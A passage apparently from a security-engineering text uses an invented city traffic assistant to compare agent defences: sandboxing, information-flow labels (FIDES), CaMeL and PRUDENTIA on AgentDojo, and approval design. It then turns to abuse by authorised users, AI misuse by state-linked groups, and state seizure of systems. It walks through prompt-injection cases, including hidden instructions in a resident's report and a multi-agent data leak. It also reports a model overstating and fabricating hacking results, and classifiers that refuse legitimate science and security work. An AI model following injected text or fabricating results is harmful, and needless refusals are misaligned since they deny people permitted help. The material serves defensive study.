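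The sandbox should also restrict outbound connections to a short list: the search program, the report store, the model supplier and the mail service. OpenAI warns that an agent with a command line and unrestricted internet access can bypass controls on its other tools. An agent that composes its own web addresses could also leak a secret by writing it into the address of a permitted website. In Meta's example, a travel assistant may therefore open only addresses that trusted sources have returned. For the same reason, the city should send its replies as plain text, without images or links written by the model.

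Any service that two sandboxes share is part of the boundary between them. In the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, a shared package service became a channel between sandboxes because agents could write to it as well as read from it. The city might make a similar mistake if it kept recent video clips in a shared cache to save time, and the cache gave a clip to any sandbox that requested it without checking the token. One hijacked session could then collect the clips from every report that morning. The city should list every shared service, including the one that looks up network names, and check who can write to it, who can read from it and whether it makes connections of its own.

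Even a perfect sandbox does not solve the first problem. The assistant needs to access the Mill Road footage and send a reply, so the sandbox has to permit both. The sandbox cannot detect whether the reply contains something from the footage.

### Following one report with labels

Information-flow control labels data by its source and sensitivity, and restricts where the labelled data may go. Dorothy Denning published a mathematical model of it in 1976. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies it to AI agents in a system called FIDES, developed at Microsoft.

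Each piece of data has two labels. One marks it as trusted or untrusted, and the other lists the people who may read it. When an agent combines two pieces of data, *x* and *y*, the result is untrusted if either of them is. Only people who may read both can read the result:

readers(*x* and *y*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*)

Two rules then cover most cases. An agent may take a consequential action only if the decision is based on trusted data, and it may send data only to people on the list of readers.

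Someone could report a blocked lane on Mill Road and hide instructions in the text telling the assistant to describe everyone who entered number 14 and to hold the traffic lights on red.

1. The program behind the form labels the report untrusted and lists the resident and the traffic office as its readers.
2. The assistant opens the report. Anything the model now writes may reflect the stranger's text, so the whole session becomes untrusted.
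3. The assistant requests footage from Mill Road. The search changes nothing, sends nothing to the resident and stays within the token's limits, so the reference monitor allows it.
4. The footage arrives with the traffic office as its only reader. The session's readers are now {resident, traffic office} ∩ {traffic office} = {traffic office}.
5. The model follows the first hidden instruction and writes a reply describing two visitors. The resident is no longer on the list of readers, so the monitor refuses to send the reply.
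6. The model follows the second instruction and requests a longer red light. This is a consequential action in an untrusted session, so the monitor refuses it too.

The monitor checks only the labels, so an attacker could not change either refusal by rewording the hidden text.

### Why labels spread, and how to make exceptions

These rules would also block an honest reply to the resident, such as "A crew is on its way to clear the lane," because it depends on the footage. If the assistant handled all the day's reports in one session, after the first report it could no longer send a reply about footage or change a signal.

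The labels spread because a language model mixes everything it reads. Nobody can reliably tell which inputs influenced a given sentence, so the system has to assume that all of them did. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls the result "label explosion". One line of research removes inputs to see whether the output changes. Another finds the messages that mattered and has the model answer again from those alone, but neither approach has solved the problem.

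FIDES avoids some of the spreading by hiding data from the model. When a tool returns untrusted text, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can then forward the text to someone without reading it. If the task requires reading the text, a second model with no tools reads it and puts its answer in another variable, which inherits the labels.

FIDES can also restrict the second model's answer to a yes or no, or to a choice from a fixed list. A yes or no carries one bit of information and a choice from eight options carries three, which is too little to contain an instruction to send an email. The policy can therefore allow the main model to act after reading such an answer.

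The city could use this for its replies. The second model looks at the clip and answers one question, whether a lane is blocked, and an ordinary program sends one of two prepared messages depending on the answer. This is declassification, a controlled release of information to someone who could not otherwise receive it. The question has to come from the city, because if hidden text could change it, an attacker might ask whether a red car stood outside number 14 at nine o'clock, then file more reports to ask about other times and work out the neighbour's routine.

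Endorsement, the corresponding exception for untrusted data, treats that data as trusted for a particular purpose. For instance, an operator might confirm a flood so that the assistant can change the signals. A digital signature can support such a decision but shouldn't settle it. It proves that a message came from the bus company, but the company may be wrong.

### CaMeL fixes the plan first

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues presented in 2025, keeps all untrusted data away from the planning model. It builds on Willison's earlier proposal to use two models, one with tools and one that reads untrusted text.

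Suppose an operator asks the assistant to summarise the week's reports from Mill Road and email the summary to the head of the traffic office. One report contains a hidden instruction to send a copy to an outside address.

1. The planning model reads the operator's request and the descriptions of the tools, but none of the reports. It writes a short program that fetches the reports, has them summarised and sends the summary to the head of the office.
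2. An interpreter, which is conventional software, runs the program and records where each value came from.
3. The second model reads the reports and writes the summary. It may fall for the hidden instruction, but it has no tools and can only produce text.
4. Before the email goes out, the interpreter checks the recipient and the origin of the summary against the city's policy.

The outside address gets nothing, because the program contains only one command to send mail and the planning model set its recipient before anyone opened the reports. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) call this property control-flow integrity in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*. Untrusted data cannot add a step to the program, though it may determine which branch runs if the planner wrote more than one. Christodorescu and colleagues see a further advantage in writing the plan as code, because engineers can analyse it with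 standard methods before it runs.

The drawback is that the planner has to write code to process results it will never see, so it needs an exact description of each tool's output format. It also struggles with a request such as "read the reports and do whatever is necessary", because the right steps depend on the reports' contents. FIDES is more flexible because its planner may read a variable's contents, but doing so makes the session untrusted and bars it from many actions.

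The city may not need a planning model for residents' reports. The steps for handling a blocked lane are the same every time, so a programmer could write them once. CaMeL is more useful for operators, whose requests vary.

### Results on AgentDojo

Most of the evidence about these designs comes from AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark that simulates an office, a travel service, a bank and the workplace chat service Slack. It has 97 ordinary tasks, such as making a reservation or a payment, and about 35 goals for an attacker, who hides instructions in emails, files and web pages. Software checks whether the agent completed the user's task and whether the attacker achieved their goal.

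*SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival system, tested CaMeL on 629 combinations of task and attack. None of the attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks and 31% of the tasks under attack. The SecureClaw system completed 59 ordinary tasks and 57% of the tasks under attack. A few attacks succeeded against it, 20 fewer than against Progent, which also completed 59 ordinary tasks.

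The comparison may be unfair to CaMeL, because the SecureClaw team had to adapt CaMeL's software to their test. Peters-Gill and colleagues, who include one of CaMeL's designers, describe the loss of usefulness in the original evaluation as comparatively modest. Neither group is neutral, but both found that CaMeL makes agents more secure and less useful.

Costa and colleagues measured the cost of labels in more detail, using GPT-4o. The table gives the percentage of ordinary tasks completed.

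| Setting | No protection | Labels and rules | FIDES with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Labels alone more than halved the completion rate in three of the four settings, and hiding data in variables recovered part of the loss. Travel was the exception because most of its tools may run in an untrusted session as long as no private data leaks. In that setting, the variables mainly hindered the model. FIDES's travel score rose from 41% to 68% with OpenAI's o1, which was better at using them.

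Against the unprotected agent, 152 attacks succeeded, and none succeeded against FIDES with its rules on. With the rules off, 21 succeeded, so hiding the data was not enough without a check on actions. FIDES blocked every attack partly because the researchers marked a field as untrusted if any AgentDojo attack used it. A city has no such list of the places where attacks will appear.

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) presents PRUDENTIA, which improves on FIDES by giving the planner the labels and rules so that it can avoid actions the monitor would block. With OpenAI's o3-mini, PRUDENTIA completed 59.1% of the tasks without human help, compared with 50.1% for FIDES.

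Stronger models also lose less performance under these designs. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL with five models on a benchmark in which several agents share professional tasks. CaMeL reduced task completion by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

Those models hardly need protection from AgentDojo's attacks. In a multi-agent version of the benchmark with no defenses, 36.1% of attacks succeeded against GPT-4.1 and none of 949 succeeded against GPT-5.5. The benchmark's attacks are fixed, so this result is weak evidence about attackers who adapt. The case for CaMeL is that its protection doesn't depend on how an attack is worded.

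The protection can fail when one agent passes work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues set up three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked them to send a co-worker a summary of job applications from a database where an attacker had put an instruction. The first two agents treated the instruction as data, but the coordinating agent pasted the summary into its request to the third. The third agent treated the whole request as its user's, planned accordingly and emailed the applicants' details to the attacker. The city would run the same risk if it pasted a resident's words into a request to the bus company's agent.

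The repair splits each request into a trusted instruction and a set of variables that the receiving planner cannot read. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on the output of a tool. On the multi-agent version of AgentDojo, the average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and zero with the two-part requests. On the professional tasks, the repair lowered the completion rate by another 3.2 percentage points on average, and by less than one point for the two strongest models.

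### When a person approves the exception

When a rule blocks a legitimate action, a person can approve it. This approval is a form of endorsement or declassification, and its value depends on how well the person understands the request. OpenAI advises showing reviewers the proposed effect, the resource it affects and the destination, not just the name of a familiar service. "Allow the assistant to send email?" gives an operator little basis for a decision. A better request is "Send a picture showing two faces from Mill Road to a private address, on the basis of text from a member of the public". Kolluri and colleagues suggest also showing the labels and the origin of the data, because an attacker cannot alter the labels.

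Approval fatigue arises when requests come so often that people stop reading them. Suppose the city receives 200 reports a day and each needs two approvals. One operator working eight hours would face a request every 72 seconds, and almost all the requests would be harmless.

Kolluri and colleagues counted how many approvals different agents would need to complete tasks on AgentDojo. With o3-mini, an agent that asked before every consequential action needed 48.2 approvals in total. Adding labels, so that the agent asked only when an action broke a rule, reduced this to 32.4. FIDES needed 18.8 and PRUDENTIA about 17. PRUDENTIA's advantage over FIDES was larger with o4-mini, where FIDES needed 36.8 approvals and PRUDENTIA 19.2, although PRUDENTIA completed slightly fewer tasks.

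Some of the reduction in approval requests comes from asking users about data instead of actions. If an email lists ten jobs, an agent can request approval for each job or ask the user once to endorse the email. A single request is less tiring but riskier. If the email also contains an eleventh job in white text on a white background, endorsing the email removes the protection against that job too. The approver should therefore see the text as the model receives it, including anything an ordinary mail program would hide.

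These figures measure how often an agent would interrupt someone, not how carefully that person would read the requests. The researchers assumed, without testing it on anyone, that people would approve every request in a successful task and reject the attacks.

Another response to fatigue is to have a model review the requests. Claude Code's "auto mode" works this way, and Willison noted that Anthropic made it the default for several subscription plans in 2026. This avoids fatigue, but attackers can mislead the model. OpenAI's guide allows the use of review models to flag doubtful cases, but never as the only protection against an effect that must not happen automatically.

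Approval can also come too late. OpenAI points out that refusing to send a message does not undo the reading of sensitive data. In the city, an outside company supplies the model, so any footage the model examines may have gone to that company's computers before an operator sees the draft reply.

### What these designs do not stop

An attacker can still supply false information for an action that the plan permits. Costa and colleagues give the example of an email that makes the second model produce an empty summary. In the city, a resident could send a photograph of last winter's flood, or hide text that persuades the second model to extract the wrong street. CaMeL would still follow its plan and send a crew to the wrong place. The best protection is to check the claim against something the resident doesn't control, such as a nearby camera or water sensor. The city can also limit the damage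 by making every signal change expire after ten minutes.

Agents that operate a computer through its screen are especially exposed, because what they see determines which branch of the plan they follow. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) applied CaMeL's approach to such agents and added checks by other models. The checks could not reliably distinguish a fake cookie banner from a real one without also flagging harmless pages, and an attack using the pixels on the screen got past even the strictest checks. Planning in advance multiplied token use by 1.88, and the strictest checks raised this to 6.57. A version of FIDES used 29.6 times as many tokens, because it called its planner again at every step.

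Labels also don't track information that leaks through an agent's behaviour. FIDES controls what an agent puts into a message, but not what an observer can infer from which actions the agent takes or when it takes them. If the assistant searched a second camera only after seeing someone at number 14, the attacker could infer from a slower reply that somebody had been there.

FIDES, PRUDENTIA and CaMeL all assume that the user, the planning model and the tools are trustworthy. They protect against an attacker who controls only text, the A1 grade on Wei and Xiong's scale. An attacker who can change a tool's description can write directly to CaMeL's planner, which treats the description as trusted. The labels must also be correct. If a technician marked the report store as trusted because it is the city's own database, the system would treat every hidden instruction in it as trusted.

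## Designing against abuse by authorised users

An operator in the city's control room can track a former partner by asking the assistant where the partner's car has been. Neither FIDES nor CaMeL would block the request, because it contains no text from a stranger and the operator is allowed to view the footage. The city requires a second operator to approve a citywide search, but a colleague will approve this one if they believe a false story about a hit-and-run. Once the city had narrowed the assistant's rights, bribing an operator became the attacker's cheapest route, and a bribed operator could tell the same story.

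### When the attacker runs the account

Access control doesn't protect a woman from an abusive husband who bought the phones, pays the bill and holds the administrator's password. In *Technology facilitated abuse and the security paradox*, Alice Hutchings (2026) argues that security engineers think of the attacker and the user as different people, but that in violent relationships the attacker is often the administrator. Such abusers need little technical skill because they use doorbell cameras, activity logs and trackers for lost keys much as the manufacturers intended.

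Software can't reliably detect when an authorised user is abusing a tracking feature, because a parent checking that a child has reached school and a man spying on his partner produce the same data. There is no malicious program for a scanner to find and no flaw that engineers could patch without breaking the feature. Consent rules add little protection, because the seller checks the buyer's credit card but not whether the person being tracked has agreed, and an abuser who controls a phone can accept every privacy notice on it.

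Companies have often left victims to protect themselves. Before manufacturers improved their warnings, a woman who suspected a hidden tracker had to guess what type it was, download the matching app and often keep scanning by hand in different places. When a victim moves out, her phone, car or earbuds may reveal her new address through an account that her former partner still administers.

Hutchings borrows from criminology the assumption that anyone can offend, and that people start or stop as their circumstances change. Checking operators' backgrounds before the city hires them is therefore not enough, because an operator with a clean record may go through a bitter separation three years later and begin to misuse their access.

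Threat models tend to overlook the victims too. In *Safer (Cyber)Spaces*, Słupska (2022) points to the "evil maid attack", a standard scenario where a hotel maid tampers with a businessman's laptop. Researchers have worked on many defences against this attack, although a violent partner is far more likely than a maid to have repeated access to someone's device. The city's own STRIDE list had the same gap. An operator's search for a former partner appeared only under repudiation, because the search itself broke no rule.

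### Weaponised design

*On Weaponised Design*, a 2018 New Design Congress essay by Cade Diehm, uses the term "weaponised design" for systems that work as designed but let people harm users. For example, in 2017 Snapchat introduced a map that could show a user's location each time she posted. A journalist compared a friend's posts with street photographs and found her apartment within moments. The friend hadn't realised she was giving her address to all her followers.

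The same year, Twitter tried to spare victims of harassment by no longer notifying them when somebody added them to a list. Harassers could then compile and share lists of targets without the targets knowing. Users protested, and Twitter reversed the change within hours.

Diehm blames such mistakes partly on the user stories that design teams work from, which are short descriptions of what a typical user wants. For example, the user story "An operator wants to find a car quickly" leaves out the car's driver and the operator's reason for looking.

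The idea of weaponised design is useful but loose. Diehm also applies it to the 2014 theft of celebrities' private photographs from Apple's servers, arguing that Apple had copied the pictures there without making the consequences clear. Poor design may have made that theft worse, but outsiders carried it out. Stronger access controls would therefore have helped, though they would do nothing about the Snapchat map.

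### Writing abuse cases

An abuse case describes how someone could use a feature to hurt another person. The design team writes it beside the ordinary use case so that anyone approving the feature reads both.

- *Use case.* An operator searches for the plate of a car that left a crash, and sends its last position to the police.
- *Abuse case.* An operator searches for a former partner's plate every night, gives "traffic incident" as the reason, and drives to wherever the car has stopped.

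The team then lists the people who don't use the feature but are affected by it. Here they include the former partner, her children, her new partner and any friend whose car she borrows. None of them has an account, so ordinary user research would miss them.

Next, the team goes through each feature as an abuser would. Nuttall's *Mitigating malicious intent with MISUSE threat modelling* presents an IBM checklist based on six things an abuser may want to do. Hutchings and colleagues have a similar checklist called HARMS. The table applies IBM's checklist to the city's search tool.

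| Aim | What the operator could do |
|---|---|
| Manipulate | Tell her that she can't hide, so she may as well come back |
| Isolate | Find out which friends she visits, and harass them |
| Spy | Follow her car, or search for her face |
| Undermine | Pick out footage that makes her look like a careless mother |
| Scare | Text her the name of the shop she has just left |
| Embarrass | Send her family a picture of her entering a clinic |

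Some abuses by authorised users need only one search. Eva Galperin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, told the Washington Post that an abuser doesn't have to watch all the time if the victim believes he could be watching at any moment. Limiting the number of searches therefore can't remove all of the danger.

### What police have done with number-plate cameras

The operator is invented, but American police officers have done the same thing with a similar system. Flock Safety's 120,000 cameras read passing number plates. About 140,000 people have active accounts, and many of them are police officers who can search the results without a warrant. The Washington Post's *How rogue officers turned a nationwide camera network into a tool* (2026) found at least 50 officers whom authorities had charged with or accused of misusing plate readers, 46 of them on Flock's system.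 In 26 cases, investigators said the officer was spying on a current or former partner, a former partner's new partner or a woman he wanted to meet.

Search logs show that a police chief in Georgia looked up his former girlfriend and her teenage daughter about 600 times, often between midnight and 4 a.m. The former girlfriend had installed cameras at home and paid a mechanic three times to look for a tracker on her car. The chief died before his trial.

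The 46 cases amount to about one for every 3,000 active Flock users, and David Ulevitch, a partner at a firm that invested in Flock, called their number "infinitesimally small". But they include only officers who were caught, and many departments hardly looked. In Joplin, Missouri, campaigners who obtained the logs found that 85% of searches had a one-word reason and under 3% were linked to a criminal case. The Institute for Justice's *The IJ Database of ALPR Abuse* (2026) mentions a Virginia officer who repeatedly entered "la la la la" as the reason without anyone noticing.

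The database lists 279 incidents, including some mistaken stops. Dozens of the entries date from August and September 2026, when more departments were checking their logs and reporters were asking about them, which suggests that the earlier count was low because fewer people were looking.

Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley, told an audience that the Georgia chief would have done it "one way or another", and that more than a million investigations a year made the trade-off acceptable. His argument would be strong if the city had to choose between the cameras as they are and no cameras, but it could keep them and restrict their use. Most of the proposed restrictions would barely affect a real investigation, because a detective looking for a stolen car already has a case number.

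### Choosing a response

For each abuse case, the team can remove the feature, limit it, slow it down, tell the affected person, or keep records that the user can't control. With any of these measures in place, a determined operator can still attempt some form of abuse.

| Response | In the city | What the operator might still try |
|---|---|---|
| Removal | Take face search away from the traffic office | Search for her car |
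| Limits | Allow a plate search only near a recorded crash, for two hours of footage | Wait for a crash near her home |
| Delay | Release non-urgent results the next day, after a supervisor has read the request | Claim that the search is urgent |
| Notice | Let her ask whether anyone has searched for her car | Follow her until she becomes suspicious |
| Independent logs | Have the city auditor keep a record that the control room can't alter | Use a colleague's login |

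Removing a feature is the only response to abuse that doesn't depend on someone checking a record or reading a request. A traffic office needs to know whether a lane is blocked, but rarely who is walking past. The city had planned to let its operators run face searches, but the abuse case is a good reason to remove that feature.

Deleting footage sooner removes some of the data instead of a feature. In August 2026, Flock cut its default storage period from 30 days to 7, although existing customers keep their current periods (Langley, 2026, *Flock Updates Privacy, Accountability, Security, and Transparency Safeguards*). For the city, the same cut would reduce the footage an operator can reach from 120,000 camera-days to 28,000. This limits what somebody who becomes curious about the past month can find, but a stalker who searches every week would miss nothing, and the Georgia chief's abuse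 lasted about 13 months.

Langley also announced that, by the end of the year, every police search will need a case code, except emergency searches, which an administrator will review. The ACLU (2026), a civil-liberties organisation, replied that officers had got past an earlier check by typing "hehehe" as their reason. A case code is more useful if a program compares it with a record that the searcher didn't create. In the city, the operator could invent an incident by filling in the public form, so a plate search should require a crash record from the police or the ambulance service.

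A limit on repeated searches would have exposed the Georgia chief quickly, since 600 searches in 13 months is about 46 a month. The city could send any plate searched more than three times in a month to the auditor. It should count searches by plate rather than by operator, because the login may not belong to the person tracking the car. The Institute for Justice lists an officer accused of using someone else's login to track his ex-wife more than 1,000 times, and a deputy who ran ten searches for a co-worker. The count also has to include every search the assistant runs, because a single request for a car's movements over the past month could trigger thousands of searches.

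Delay is the hardest response to apply to police work. Christian Quinn, a former police commander, told the Washington Post that officers usually need plate information quickly and that waiting for a warrant could slow them in responding to a threat. A traffic office has fewer emergencies. It can release urgent results at once and have the auditor read those requests the next morning.

Flock now has a tool that automatically looks for suspicious patterns. According to Fortune (2026), the company will make it compulsory for police customers by January 1 and will lock out a suspected user until somebody reviews the case. Morales, in *Police officer arrested after tracking ex-girlfriend on Flock camera system*, reports that the tool flagged a Kentucky officer who had allegedly made 2,048 searches for the mother of his child, labelled as a drugs investigation. Police arrested him the next day.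 But the alleged searches took place between January and May, months before the tool flagged them, and 241 of them were made while she had a protection order against him. The ACLU points out that nobody has tested the tool independently, so it might catch 95% of offenders or 5%.

An alert also has to reach someone other than the abuser. The Georgia chief ran the department that his former girlfriend would have had to complain to. In Milwaukee, a detective who had investigated a colleague's misuse of Flock now faces charges of misusing it himself. The city's alerts should therefore go to the auditor as well as the control room's manager.

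### When telling the victim is dangerous

Letting people find out that they have been searched for can expose abuse that supervision misses. The Institute for Justice's *Police Have Reportedly Used License Plate Readers to Stalk Romantic Interests* describes a Milwaukee officer accused of nearly 180 searches for his partner and one of her exes. The case came to light only because the victims looked up their own plates on a website that collects published police logs.

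However, an automatic letter could put a victim in danger. Hutchings warns that an abuser who discovers that a survivor is seeking help, or hiding her tracks, may take it as a challenge to his control and become violent. The city knows only the registered keeper of a car, who may be the abusive husband. If an operator helped the police look for a missing woman, a letter about the search could reveal to her husband that she had gone to them. A public website has a similar weakness, because anyone who knows her plate can look it up.

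The city should therefore give out this information on request, after checking who is asking, and let the person choose how to receive it. A domestic-violence service could ask on someone's behalf. But people ask only if they suspect something, so the auditor still has to look for victims who never ask. The woman in Georgia, for example, at first believed the chief's claim that he had looked once.

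Victims also need records they can use as evidence. The judge in Georgia refused a restraining order because the woman had no evidence of stalking, although the police logs contained every search. A certified copy of the logs might have changed that decision. Hutchings argues that technical fixes on their own can detect abuse without giving victims a way to escape it.

### Customers who misuse AI services

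AI companies have the same difficulty with their customers. A request to look for weaknesses in a network may come from a company's own security tester or from a spy, and both may have paid for their accounts.

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using its coding agent to break into other organisations, and concluded that the Chinese state was sponsoring the group. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that the group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a handful of them. People chose the targets, approved each move from exploring a network to attacking it, and decided which data to steal. Anthropic estimates that the model did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In one sequence, the model spent one to four hours finding and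 exploiting a flaw, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings.

Anthropic based its estimate on the pace and volume of requests, which reached several per second. Such a share depends on what one counts, since ten minutes spent choosing a target may matter more than hours of scanning. The model's output also overstated results and sometimes included fabricated ones, such as passwords that didn't work, so people had to check it.

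The sustained activity eventually set off Anthropic's detection systems. Investigators spent ten days working out the extent of the operation while they banned accounts, warned the affected organisations and contacted the authorities. Detection limited the campaign but came too late to prevent some break-ins.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that by September 2026 this way of working had spread from states to criminals and lone individuals. The report covers cases from the previous nine months. One group, which Anthropic links to Russian espionage, targeted more than 20 organisations, many of them connected to Ukraine or military drones. The group also found flaws in camera-streaming services that let it watch people's live video.

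Some customers used the model to monitor whole populations. A single consultant working for Mali's security authorities had it design a system for intercepting communications on all the country's mobile networks. A Chinese intelligence unit that watched religious groups had once needed several teams of analysts, but with an AI assistant, one office could produce thousands of investigations a month. Large surveillance programmes used to need many willing participants, any of whom might refuse or talk to a journalist. AI weakens that check by reducing the number of people needed.

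Other companies report similar activity. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described a Russian operation and an Iranian one. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) adds that the Iranians placed almost 100 articles under invented names, and that the Russians ran a fake research centre in Latin America whose local staff apparently didn't know who they worked for. The Russians mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to a superior. A filter for propaganda alone would have missed much of that use.

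Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) describes attackers shifting to using AI on an industrial scale. Google also found the first case in which it believes an attacker used AI to develop a zero-day exploit, which targets a flaw that has no fix yet. The attacker planned to use the exploit widely, but Google may have prevented this by finding it first.

The companies choose which cases to publish, and Anthropic describes its own as notable and novel, not typical. The reports show what some customers have done, but not how common misuse is.

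### Classifiers, account patterns and vetted customers

A usage classifier is a program that checks requests or answers and blocks those that look like forbidden uses. Its designers must decide how to handle doubtful requests. Anthropic adds a safety margin, so a request must look clearly safe to get through, and made the margin wider for Claude Fable 5 than for earlier models.

SC Media reports that in Anthropic's tests, the safeguards blocked every offensive task when nobody tried to get around them. An automated attacker that kept trying succeeded in 5.4% of attempts, compared with 56.6% against Claude Opus 4.8. The improvement is large, but the tasks were mostly simple and unlike real attacks.

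A classifier that checks each message separately can miss a pattern that is obvious over a week, so companies also examine whole accounts. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes the process. Detection tools, staff or outside partners flag suspicious activity, investigators review the account and try to identify the person behind it, and the company bans the account and uses the case to improve its safeguards. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It hasn't published how many offenders it missed or how many honest customers it banned. Anthropic admits in its September report that its safeguards worked unevenly against Chinese security services. In one case the model refused a request but later complied, and in another it helped through many sessions without being stopped.

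Banned customers may return or switch to another company's models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that they may use several companies' models for different parts of an operation. Sharing information between companies helps address this. For example, Anthropic found one political campaign in Kenya through a tip from OpenAI.

The third defence is to check who the customer is and give vetted people more freedom. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reports that OpenAI planned to offer a less restricted model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, to thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams who passed its checks. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has had three levels of access since October 2026. Applicants prove their identity, describe their security work and confirm that they have certain protections of their own. Individuals can get only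 the Defense level.

Vetting makes a customer identifiable, but it can't guarantee good behaviour. A vetted company may employ someone who sells access, just as the police employed the people who used Flock for stalking. Outsiders can also steal a customer's credentials. One criminal described in Anthropic's September report used a company's stolen key for about three weeks.

### What honest users pay

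Safeguards that block attackers also block some of the people who defend against them. Anthropic reported that Fable 5 handed over to the less capable Opus 4.8 in fewer than 5% of sessions. Anti-Abuse explains that this figure includes justified blocks as well as mistaken ones, so the share of sessions with a mistaken block must be lower.

An average refusal rate can hide a much higher rate in particular fields. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes tests by the firm Vals AI in which Opus 4.8 answered the questions that Fable 5 refused. The score on a set of graduate-level science questions was 93.18%, but it fell to 55.56% when Vals counted the refusals as failures, so Fable 5 must have refused more than a third of the set. Across all the tests, the same change lowered the score only from 75.14% to 74.92%. Safeguards that most users would hardly notice might interrupt a biologist or chemist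 throughout the day.

Security workers complain of the same thing. One told SecurityBrief US that ordinary terms for known software flaws often triggered the safeguards. A defender who has to fix a flaw by the evening may not be able to look for another model, as an attacker with plenty of time can.

Anthropic replies that the older model still answers blocked requests, that professionals can apply for vetted access, and that it will make the classifiers more precise. This is reasonable for a large security team, but less useful to an independent researcher whose work needs more than the Defense level. The case for a wide margin is strongest when a model can do something dangerous that other available models can't, because once attackers can get the same help elsewhere, the margin mainly burdens defenders.

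Finding misuse also requires companies to look at what their customers do. Anthropic's September report quotes internal messages in which the operator of a fake-news network in Bangladesh boasted that "no one knows the news is fake". The same access lets a company read a lawyer's notes or a patient's questions. Anthropic has also required vetted security customers to let it store their data, which may include details of unfixed flaws.

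The companies can answer that they wouldn't have found the 2025 campaign without this kind of monitoring, and that its targets had a right to protection too. That is a stronger justification for examining suspicious accounts than for keeping everyone's conversations. The employees who can open those conversations are also authorised users, and one of them may use that access to read a former partner's conversations. An AI company should write an abuse case for this too, require employees to record a reason for opening a conversation, and have somebody outside the investigating team review the log.

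## Limiting military use and seizure by states

An auditor can stop an operator in the city's control room from tracking a former partner, but a government can order the auditor to hand over the footage. A state can militarise a civilian system without a software flaw or a dishonest employee, so the controls against hijacking and abuse often don't apply. Designers can still reduce what a state would gain and increase the number of people who would have to cooperate.

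### Four routes to a civilian system

A hostile state can break into a system, and the home state can order or buy access to it. A new owner can change the system's purpose, and a thief can take the technology to another country.

Russian military intelligence took the first route with internet-connected cameras, which one of its units began searching for in March 2022. NSA's *Russian GRU Targeting Western Logistics Entities and Technology Companies* (2025), published with agencies from ten other countries, describes the method. The unit's servers sent each device a request for a description of its video stream and tried manufacturers' published default passwords. A camera that accepted one sent back a snapshot and its settings. In a sample of more than 10,000 targeted cameras, 81% of the attempts were in Ukraine, 9.9% in Romania and 4% in Poland. The sample doesn't show how often the attempts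 succeeded. The agencies think the unit probably used cameras near border crossings, military sites and railway stations to follow aid into Ukraine.

The unit also used municipal traffic cameras, which the advisory calls legitimate services. When a city publishes live pictures for drivers, foreign intelligence services can watch them too, and stronger passwords won't prevent that. The city could publish the word "clear" or "blocked" instead of a picture, at least near the rail yard. For cameras that aren't public, the Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends installing updates, turning off unused features and regularly checking who has access.

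A government can often simply buy the technology it wants from a domestic company. The US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, began using Anthropic's model Claude in military operations in 2024, according to a court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). During the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on February 28, 2026, Claude reportedly ran inside Maven, a targeting system from the contractor Palantir. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) reports that Maven helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

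One strike in that war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Newsweek says that press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, but the Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26. Palantir says no evidence shows its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). The military says humans make the final decisions, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the same in June, but did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the school strike, as The Next Web reported that month. Nobody has publicly established that Claude contributed to the strike. The case shows that a supplier may not know how a customer is using its product, even after a disaster.

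The sale of Character.AI, whose users confide in invented companions, shows how data can pass to a new owner. The company announced its bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, and 42 attorneys general objected to a sale of users' chats, TechSpot reported in November. In early December a buyer won the platform at auction with a bid of more than $32 million, subject to court approval. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (December 2026) says that user data will move with the platform, except that of users under 18. There is no sign that the buyer has a military purpose, but another company's buyer might be a defence contractor or a front for an intelligence service. The city's camera supplier could also be sold, so the city's contract should suspend the supplier's maintenance access after any change of ownership until the city approves the new owner.

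Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, took the fourth route. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. The US Justice Department said he had stolen thousands of pages about Google's AI technology to benefit China. According to the indictment, he pasted material into a note-taking app on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. The files described the chips and software on which Google trains its models. A state could use the same technology to train military models, though the conviction doesn't show that any army used the files.

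### Collecting less and deleting sooner

Data is safe from state seizure only if it doesn't exist. If the traffic office just needs to know whether a lane is blocked, some cameras could count vehicles on the device and send a number instead of video. A government could order the city to change the software, but it would get no video from before the change, and engineers would have to make the change visibly.

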